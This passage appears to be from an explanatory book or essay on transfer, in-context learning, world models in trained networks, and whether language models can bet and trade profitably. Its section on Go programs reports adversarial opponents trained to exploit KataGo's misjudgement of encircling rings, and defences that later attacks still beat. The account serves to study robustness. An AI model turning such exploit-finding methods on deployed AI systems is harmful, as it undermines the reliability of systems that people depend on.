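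This is close to what Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements would predict. The shared element that transfers is "find the earlier match and copy what came next", which is useful in automata, brackets and English. But a model trained on English develops the circuit for this anyway, and Fittschen and colleagues saw the advantage fade as the baseline model developed it. That also fits the disappearing gains that Stern and colleagues found. The gains at 100 billion tokens fit less well, unless better starting weights would have removed them too.

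Loss may also be the wrong measure of transfer. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes a warm-up on stacks, lists in which the last item added is the first removed. The warm-up raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require combining several facts, while perplexity barely changed. A warm-up on queues, where the first item added is the first removed, did not give the same gains. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. Training on music, artificial grammars and automata lowered the loss but did not reliably improve results on linguistic tests, and more language data lowered the loss more efficiently. Across these studies, far transfer from abstract patterns looks real but small, and very sensitive to the choice of pattern.

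### Why a good predictor learns from examples

An induction circuit does a simple kind of in-context learning, since it completes patterns that appear only in the model's current input. There is a general reason to expect prediction training to produce more in-context learning.

Suppose that every training sequence comes from a two-step process. The process first draws a task t, with probability P(t), and then writes out examples of it: inputs x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ. The model sees the examples but not t, and has to predict the answer y to a new input x. Training penalises it by −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones given everything in its input. If the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the task, the rules of probability say what those are:

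P(y | x, examples) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) · P(t | examples)

P(t | examples) ∝ P(t) · P(y₁ | x₁, t) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, t)

The best prediction is an average of the best predictions for each task, weighted by how common the task was in training and how well it fits the examples. A network can reach the lowest possible loss only if its output matches this average, so it has to infer, in effect, which task it is facing. It doesn't have to store a list of tasks or calculate the average task by task.

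Say there are two tasks, "add 2" and "double", equally common in training, and the new input is 5.

| Examples seen | Weight on "add 2" | Weight on "double" | Prediction for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7 or 10, equally likely |
| 2 → 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7 or 10, equally likely |
| 2 → 4, 3 → 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The first example fits both rules, so it changes nothing. The second fits only doubling, since adding 2 to 3 gives 5. If "add 2" had been nine times as common as doubling in training, the model should have put 90% on the answer 7 after the first example, and the second would still have ruled out "add 2". With some errors in the training data, the weight on "add 2" would fall to nearly zero instead of exactly zero.

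Now suppose the examples are 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. A person would soon think of squaring, but squaring is not among the training tasks. Both weights are zero, so the formula gives no answer. The derivation explains how a model picks out a task it already knows, but it gives no reason to expect success on a new one.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

A model that follows the formula perfectly should therefore fail on new tasks however many tasks it has trained on, because it gives weight only to those. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), by Allan Raventós and colleagues, tested whether real networks behave this way. The tasks were regression problems, in which a hidden set of coefficients determines how y depends on x. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used for language models, on M different tasks,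 varying M but keeping the total number of training sequences the same.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as the formula prescribes. Their errors on familiar tasks closely matched those of the ideal average over the M tasks, and they could not solve new ones. Networks trained on enough tasks could solve new ones, and for the smaller networks in the study this change came at M ≈ 2^11.5, or roughly 2,900 tasks. Beyond that point, their learning curves looked like those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of different tasks. Training for four times as many steps made little difference to the curves.

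Above the threshold, the networks solved new problems because they departed from the best possible strategy for their training data. This is plausibly because a network can learn one procedure for regression more easily than thousands of separate sets of coefficients. The same reasoning may apply to the neural cellular automata, where every sequence had its own rule, so memorising rules would not have helped.

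The figure of 2,900 is specific to those networks and problems, and nobody can count the tasks in a collection of web pages to compare. More importantly, the "new" tasks were all regression problems with new coefficients. Training on diverse regression problems taught the networks to solve new ones, but the experiment gives no evidence that they became any better at sorting lists or playing Nim.

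### TabPFN, a general learner for tables

TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, shows how far this kind of learning can go within one family of tasks. Its developers generated artificial tables from structural causal models, which are random systems in which some variables determine others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million of these tables. For each table, the model saw some rows with their labels and had to predict the labels of the rest.

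A user gives the model the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table together and gets all the predictions in a single pass. McCarter (2025) points out in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* that "fitting" the model to new data only means storing the data. In terms of the formula above, each task t is a possible system of causes, and TabPFN approximates the average over all of them. This doesn't establish whether it represents those causes internally, as a model of the world would.

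TabPFN's developers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets with up to 10,000 samples. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, found that the model sometimes outperformed LASSO, a standard technique for linear relationships, even on data that satisfied LASSO's assumptions. The model was trained only on artificial tables, and *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real ones improved results on 29 small datasets.

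A model trained without any real tables can predict fraud from one table and disease from another, which is very far transfer in subject matter. But the format is always a table with one column to predict. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the original version took at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, and did poorly with categories such as country or product type.

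An insurer could give such a model a few hundred past claims, marked as fraudulent or honest, and get the probability that each new claim is fraudulent without training anything. The insurer would still have to do the open-ended parts of the job, such as deciding what counts as fraud and which claims to investigate, and more tables of the same kind would not teach the model to do them.

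## Whether a good predictor has a model of its domain

It is unclear whether TabPFN represents the causes behind a table, and the same doubt applies to any good predictor. A predictor's skill could come from a world model, an internal representation that tracks the state of a domain and predicts how that state changes. It could also come from shortcuts that happen to give right answers on familiar data.

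Whether a predictor has a model of its domain matters for transfer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two newcomers to a town, one who studied the map and one who memorised routes. Only the first can work out which of two shops is nearer, or get home when a bridge closes. Both do equally well on the memorised routes, so a test has to go beyond those routes to tell them apart.

In one such test, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to work out some fact about the domain from only the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, and does much worse on an untrained copy of the network, then training has put information about that fact into the activations.

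The network might not use that information, though. Researchers test this by editing the activations to encode a different fact and checking whether the network's output changes to match. They can also alter the task instead of the network, for example by putting the network in situations that were rare in its training data.

### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small GPT-style networks to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far, without giving them the board or the rules. One network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on roughly 110,000 championship games.

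The top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the team picked one of the four possible first moves and retrained the network without any games that began with it.

The best probe identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to change the colour of one disc, and checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. Memorised positions would not help with those boards, so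 the network must compute legal moves from something like a board.

These probes were small neural networks themselves, so they may have computed part of the board state rather than just reading it from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, a probe that could only take weighted sums of activations was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

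The Othello result holds for more than one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

But the network also uses something besides the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network has both a board representation and a cruder rule.

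### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The true map had 4,580 intersections. Some networks trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

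All of the networks looked excellent on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen in training.

The researchers then ran two harder tests. The first compared two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. The second test forced detours. At each step, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, making sure that a route to the destination still existed.

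| Training routes | Number of routes | Same place treated alike (1 = always) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of steps | Detour at 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors by a network with a good map couldn't account for this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

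That conclusion was wrong for the network trained on random walks, which had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection near its destination, the network's next turn was usually right for the new position.

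This happened mostly in situations that were rare in training, such as when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%. A network that has a map but sometimes fails to use it can therefore make errors that suggest it has no map.

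The rebuttal covers only that network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13% and 17% of intersections. Those networks did represent the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. Knowing that direction and some common streets may be enough for an ordinary trip but not for a detour.

The random-walk network also had a compass. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations, so even a good map doesn't enable a network to plan a route.

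### Orbits without the law of gravity

Newton's law of gravitation explains falling apples and tides as well as the orbits of planets, so a network that had learned the law from orbits should be able to answer other questions about gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

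The researchers then gave the network some further training to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the one that best described the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities took the same test, the program found Newton's law every time.

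A trial with the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's path with ten force values, not identified as forces, and had to supply the rest. Newton's law was surely in their training data, but they did not apply it. The trial covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. The network never learned an accurate map of space, which it would need to calculate distances.

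Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given.

| Past positions visible | R² for the ellipse's dimensions | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network represented the shape of the orbit, as Kepler had described it before Newton, when it was given a long history of positions, but it represented the force when it was given only two. The evidence comes from probes alone, so it doesn't establish that the network used these quantities in its calculations. Newton's equation needs exactly two positions, so the researchers built in a useful piece of physics by choosing that number.

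The network with the longer history predicted better. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than simulating a force from two points, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description. That description models orbits well, but it would be little use for predicting the path of a rocket with its engine on.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Children learn a short, general algorithm for arithmetic at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined whether four language models use anything like it. The models, which included two sizes of Llama 3, had no extra training on arithmetic. They had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any intermediate steps.

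To find which parts of the network mattered, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on sums it got right. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, accounted for most of that performance.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others depend on facts such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together favour 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind.

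They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other rules also contributed to the right answer. In saved copies of one model from earlier in training, the same kind of rules already accounted for most of its accuracy on sums, and there was no sign of a general algorithm developing later.

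Written subtraction works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same few operations on each digit, whereas a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with six-digit numbers. The models were at a disadvantage, since Llama 3 processes every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might learn something different. A model can also follow the school method by writing out its steps, even if its layers contain only partial rules.

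### A gap in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, receives the board position as input, whereas the Othello networks had to infer it from a list of moves. KataGo still has to judge which groups of stones are in danger of capture. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo badly misjudges this danger when its own stones form a ring around some of the opponent's.

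An opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of their games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. The opponent won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences:

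- KataGo's developer had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. The program then won every game against the original opponent, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, the latest in the study, even when KataGo searched deeply.
- The researchers put a defender through nine rounds of training against ever-newer opponents. It beat nearly all the attacks it had trained on. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, though deeper search made the defender harder to beat.
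- They built a program with a different type of neural network. It had the same weakness, so the original network design was not the cause.

The defences made attacks harder to find and less reliable, but the programs learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. People can easily deal with the variations once they understand the idea. Despite their extraordinary skill, the programs failed at very near transfer, from one ring to a slightly different one. Tseng's team suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against copies of itself, because two players with the same blind spot are unlikely to explore it.

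### Does good prediction require a world model?

A common argument holds that a network can't keep getting better at prediction without eventually learning how its domain works. Vafa and colleagues proved a version of this for domains with fixed rules and a finite number of states, such as board games and street maps. Let m(a | s) be the probability that a model gives to step a after a legal sequence s. The condition is that, for every legal s and every a,

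m(a | s) > 0 exactly when a is a legal next step.

A sequence is legal only if each of its steps is, so a model that meets the condition can produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones. The researchers call this recovering the world model.

The condition has to hold exactly for every legal sequence, including those that never appear in training. The conclusion also applies only to the model's outputs. An impossibly large lookup table would meet the condition, so even perfect prediction wouldn't prove that a network contains anything like a map.

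The argument fails if prediction is only nearly perfect. Vafa's team give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, using no information about the board, always makes a legal move while no column is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

The effect of rare inputs is easy to calculate. A model's average error is

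average error = Σₓ P(x) · error(x)

where P(x) is how often situation x occurs. Suppose a taxi network always failed in the rare situations that Beckmann's team identified, and never failed elsewhere. It would be right 99.9% of the time on its training distribution, where those situations make up 0.1% of cases, but 94.6% of the time on the harder test. Training would also do little to correct the fault, because the fault adds so little to the average. Small errors matter more over long sequences, too. A 1% chance of an illegal turn at each step leaves only a 67% chance of completing 40 turns without one, if the errors are independent.

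A network may also learn only the distinctions that its predictions require. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

The team also tested whether having learned the game helped with new tasks that depended on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer when two games had led to the same board, compared with 0.71 without that training. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62 with the training and 0.84 without it. So although probes can find a board in a network like this one, the network doesn't necessarily use it when learning something new.

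The choice of training data seems to matter a great deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model recovers the structure of the world only to the extent that predicting its data requires it. Random play reaches board positions that experts avoid, and random walks include streets that taxis would not normally take. The Othello network trained on random games continued to play almost perfectly after forced move changes, while the network trained on championship games failed immediately.

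Random data was also more plentiful in both studies. In Othello there were nearly 200 times as many random games, so quantity could explain much of the difference. Quantity is a weaker explanation for the taxis, because training a much larger network on 31 million shortest routes instead of 2.9 million didn't make its map more coherent. Records of experts at work may be poor training data on their own for a developer who wants skill to transfer, since they contain few mistakes or recoveries.

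### Evidence from larger models

Large language models train on far more varied data than any of these networks, which should help. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that fairly small language models can keep track of the things in an ordinary story better than people can.

Consistency over many steps is harder. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on running a simulated world, where they had to turn events into correct changes of state and carry the consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model did worst at checking whether one event could have caused another.

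*Agentic Large Language Models* describes what language models have learned as something like "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches". In most cases researchers can read the state of the world from a model's activations, but the model doesn't use it reliably. To work around this, the book suggests having the model keep an explicit map, a file of notes or a simulation program outside the network and consult it when needed. People can then inspect and correct the world model.

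## From detecting an opportunity to acting on it

Suppose a trader has a model that predicts prices well, either because it tracks the state of the market or because its shortcuts happen to work. The trader still has to choose how much to stake on each prediction and judge whether the pattern will last once people trade on it. Even with good predictions, the trader can lose money by getting either decision wrong.

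### How much to stake

The usual starting point is a formula that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r for every 1 staked, then staking a fraction f of one's wealth gives an expected growth in the logarithm of wealth of

g(f) = p · ln(1 + r·f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

Logarithms are useful here because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, so its logarithm adds up. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the fraction that maximises this growth:

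f* = (r·p − (1 − p)) / r

An even-money bet has r = 1. If it wins 55% of the time, the best stake is 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of wealth. The table shows what happens to £100 over 200 such bets.

| Stake | Expected log growth per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | £212 | £271 |
| 10% | 0.005 | £272 | £732 |
| 20% | −0.0001 | £97 | about £5,200 |
| 30% | −0.016 | £4 | about £37,000 |

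The prediction is equally good in every row, but a typical bettor nearly triples their money in one and is wiped out in another. The average is highest in the last row only because a few extremely lucky bettors end up with fortunes.

A bettor who thought the chance of winning was 65% instead of 55% would stake 30% under the formula. Overestimating the chance by ten points is therefore enough to ruin a bettor who picks the right side. For this reason, professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter did so with his computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races.

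A forecast also has to be better than the market's, and "better" can be measured in more than one way. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
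| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

By squared error, the forecast (0.92) is slightly closer to the truth than the market (0.98). But a bettor who followed Kelly's rule and divided all their money between the outcomes in proportion to the forecast would lose 28% on average. Kelly's rule makes money when the forecast beats the market on a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises assigning a 4% probability to an outcome that happens 80% of the time.

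Gu and colleagues prove that each standard measure of accuracy has a matching bet that makes money on average whenever the forecast beats the market on that measure and trading costs are low enough. For squared error, the bet is to buy 2 · (forecast − price) contracts on each outcome, selling where the number is negative. In the example, this bet earns an average of 14 cents. They also report encouraging results from a month of live trading on the prediction market Kalshi, where one of them works.

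*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five betting rules on the same archive of AI forecasts. Staking $10 on every forecast that implied a profit lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the expected profit lost 55.5%, because the biggest apparent opportunities included the model's biggest mistakes. The paper's own rule, which filtered out doubtful forecasts and then staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, gained 15.9%. No rule made more than 58 trades, so the gain could easily be luck. The paper also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made an agent more accurate but lowered its trading return.

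### Trading on tomorrow's front page

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 finance-trained young adults. Elm Wealth is an investment firm whose book is about how much to invest, so it has an interest in showing that the amount matters.

Each player got $50 and saw the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early for 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with price movements blacked out. They could bet on US stocks and government bonds rising or falling, with up to 50 times their money in each. The average player finished with $51.62, and one in six went bust. They got the direction right on 51.5% of trades and didn't bet more on the days when they were more often right. Elm Wealth calculated that nobody would have gone bust with fixed bets of six times their money on stocks and eight times on bonds. But the players might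 have been more careful with their own savings than with the $50 they were given.

Five very successful professional traders also played. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the possible bets, and on average finished with 2.3 times their starting money.

In June 2026, Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* reported the same test on four language models. The models read the text of the front pages and were told to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose whole savings were at stake. Each played ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million.

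| Model | Direction right | Average stock bet, as a multiple of wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8 | $2.59 million |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9 | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 11.9 | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7 | $0.49 million |

All four bet far too much for the kind of investor they were supposed to act as. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained an average of 8.3% per trading day but still lost nearly half its money, because its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 0.083 − 0.142 = −0.059 per day in this case.

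Yet all four models gave excellent answers, based on Kelly's formula, when Elm Wealth asked how to bet on a biased coin. They did not apply the formula to markets without help. When Elm Wealth told the stronger versions to read its book first, Gemini's average stock bet fell from 14.6 to 3.3 times its wealth, and it finished with $1.30 million. Gemini's predictions hardly improved, so nearly all of the gain came from smaller bets.

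The models' skill at prediction is less certain. The game has only 30 different bets, so guessing would often produce a score as far from 50% as Claude's, and playing the same days ten times doesn't add new bets. The models may also have remembered what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Elm Wealth checked the reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of cheating, but a model could use a vague memory without writing it down.

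KellyBench found a similar gap between knowing and doing. Grady and colleagues had five models bet through a simulated season of English football, using historical data and real odds. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. One Kimi run wrote a correct function for sizing bets by the Kelly criterion, never used it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Better bet sizing alone would not have made the models profitable, because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers' and the odds included a margin of about 5%.

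### Seeing an event and causing it

A trader who sees a central bank cut interest rates wants to know the probability that stocks will rise given the cut. The bank needs to know the probability that stocks will rise if it makes a cut. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes these as P(rise | cut) and P(rise | do(cut)), and one can be high when the other is low.

In a made-up history of 200 months, the economy is weak in half of them, and the bank usually cuts rates in those months.

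| Economy | Months with a cut | Stocks rose | Months without a cut | Stocks rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Strong | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 63 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 44 (44%) | 100 | 66 (66%) |

Overall, stocks rose less often in months with a cut. But within each kind of economy they rose more often with one. The two probabilities weight the rows differently:

P(rise | cut) = 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.44

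P(rise | do(cut)) = 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.60

The first calculation uses the mix of economies in which the bank cut rates. The second uses the mix in all 200 months, because a decision to cut wouldn't change how often the economy had been weak beforehand. The corresponding figures without a cut are 0.66 and 0.50. Observing a cut therefore lowers the chance of a rise by 22 percentage points, while making one raises it by 10. The second calculation is valid only if nothing except the state of the economy affects both the bank's decision and the stock market. If nobody had recorded that state, you couldn't work out the effect of a cut even from unlimited data on cuts and stock prices.

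A small trader can profit from the first probability without understanding causes, as long as the bank keeps making decisions the same way. If the bank used the same predictor to set policy, it would stop cutting rates and make things worse. A pattern recogniser that is good enough for betting on an event can therefore be dangerously wrong when used to decide whether to cause it.

The most reliable way to measure the effect of a change is to make it and see what happens. Wang did this with AI trading agents, which are language models connected to software that supplies prices and news and carries out their orders. Removing all the headlines changed the agents' returns by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Replacing the headlines with ones about the wrong companies also made no clear difference. Someone who only watched the agents might have concluded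 that the news was helping, because those that traded actively tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, and in one set of runs they gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions.

### Trades that change the market

Buying shares because their price is predicted to rise pushes the price towards the predicted level. Suppose a fund correctly predicts that a $100 share will be worth $101 tomorrow, and each 1,000 shares it buys raise the price by one cent. It would make $9,500 by buying 10,000 shares and $50,000 by buying 100,000, but nothing by buying 200,000, because the average price paid would then be $101. The most profitable purchase is 100,000 shares, which also raises the price to $101, so nobody else can then profit from the same prediction.

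Other traders then learn from the altered prices. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, from the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives the example of a clumsy seller whose orders would push a stock down 1% in a day. A trader who recognises this buys when the stock is down 0.5%, expecting it to recover. The purchase stops the fall, so the full 1% drop never appears in the data. A rival who notices the smaller pattern may start buying slightly earlier, when the stock is down 0.45%. Eventually, a careful analyst could conclude that such sales barely move prices and dismiss the signal as noise, even though others are already using it.

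A model trained on this history would learn how prices behave when other people are exploiting the pattern. To predict what would happen if they stopped, it would need information about what they were doing and why. They might all stop together. Capital Gains describes how, in 2007, many funds had borrowed to make similar trades, so when some began selling, the others also lost money and had to sell.

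The same thing could happen if many traders relied on similar AI models. If each trader's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over a large number of traders can't fall below ρ · σ². *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that models with higher general scores behave more alike, which raises ρ. Their individual errors may be smaller, but if ρ rises by a larger factor than σ² falls, the market as a whole becomes riskier, and testing one model at a time can't detect this.

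### Do general test scores predict returns?

Several groups have let language models trade on live prices, so the models can't have memorized the outcome. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models a portfolio of US stocks and another of contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stock-trading contest with simulated money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a contest that began in April 2026 and mainly involved currencies.

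| Trial | Length | Market | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 50 trading days | US stocks | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 trading days | Polymarket | −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7 weeks | US stocks and funds | GPT-5 −1.0%, DeepSeek-V3 +14.2% |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | Mainly currencies | −15.1% to +9.9% |

General ability was a poor guide to returns in all three trials. Yu and colleagues compared returns with scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers. The correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. In the contest run by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored high on general tests but returned less than the S&P 500 index's 4.3%. HKU Business School found that its trading results did not fully match those of its earlier reasoning tests.

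These results don't establish that general ability is useless for trading. With 21 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.43 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the −0.38 is not. The true correlation for stocks could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. *TraderBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 between scores on professional tasks and on trading tasks, but with nine models that could be due to chance.

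The rankings also changed from one market to another. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest return in the contest run by Jiang and colleagues, while the later DeepSeek V3.2 came last in Hong Kong. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 made the most on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all 21 models, risk-adjusted performance on stocks had almost no correlation with risk-adjusted performance on Polymarket. Either trading skill did not transfer between markets, or the results were mostly luck.

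### Separating skill from luck

Wang measured the effect of luck by running the same models repeatedly through three past periods in the US stock market, including most of 2026. The agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run can't reliably rank most of them.

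An agent can also make money just by holding stocks while the market rises. To remove this effect, Wang fitted the equation

return above cash = α + β₁ · market + β₂ · size + β₃ · growth + β₄ · momentum + error

The β terms measure how much the agent's returns moved with those of the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, which comes from choosing particular stocks well. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. A simple rule that followed price trends earned 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

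With a year of trading, the typical uncertainty (standard error) in alpha was 7.2 percentage points. Detecting a true alpha of 5% a year would therefore take about eight years, but the live trials lasted no more than ten weeks. Wang tested only small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on more than two years of Chinese stock prices and reached a similar conclusion. It disguised the companies and dates so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Most of the returns came from following the market or an investment style. Stock selection added roughly nothing to one model's returns and lost money for the other nine.

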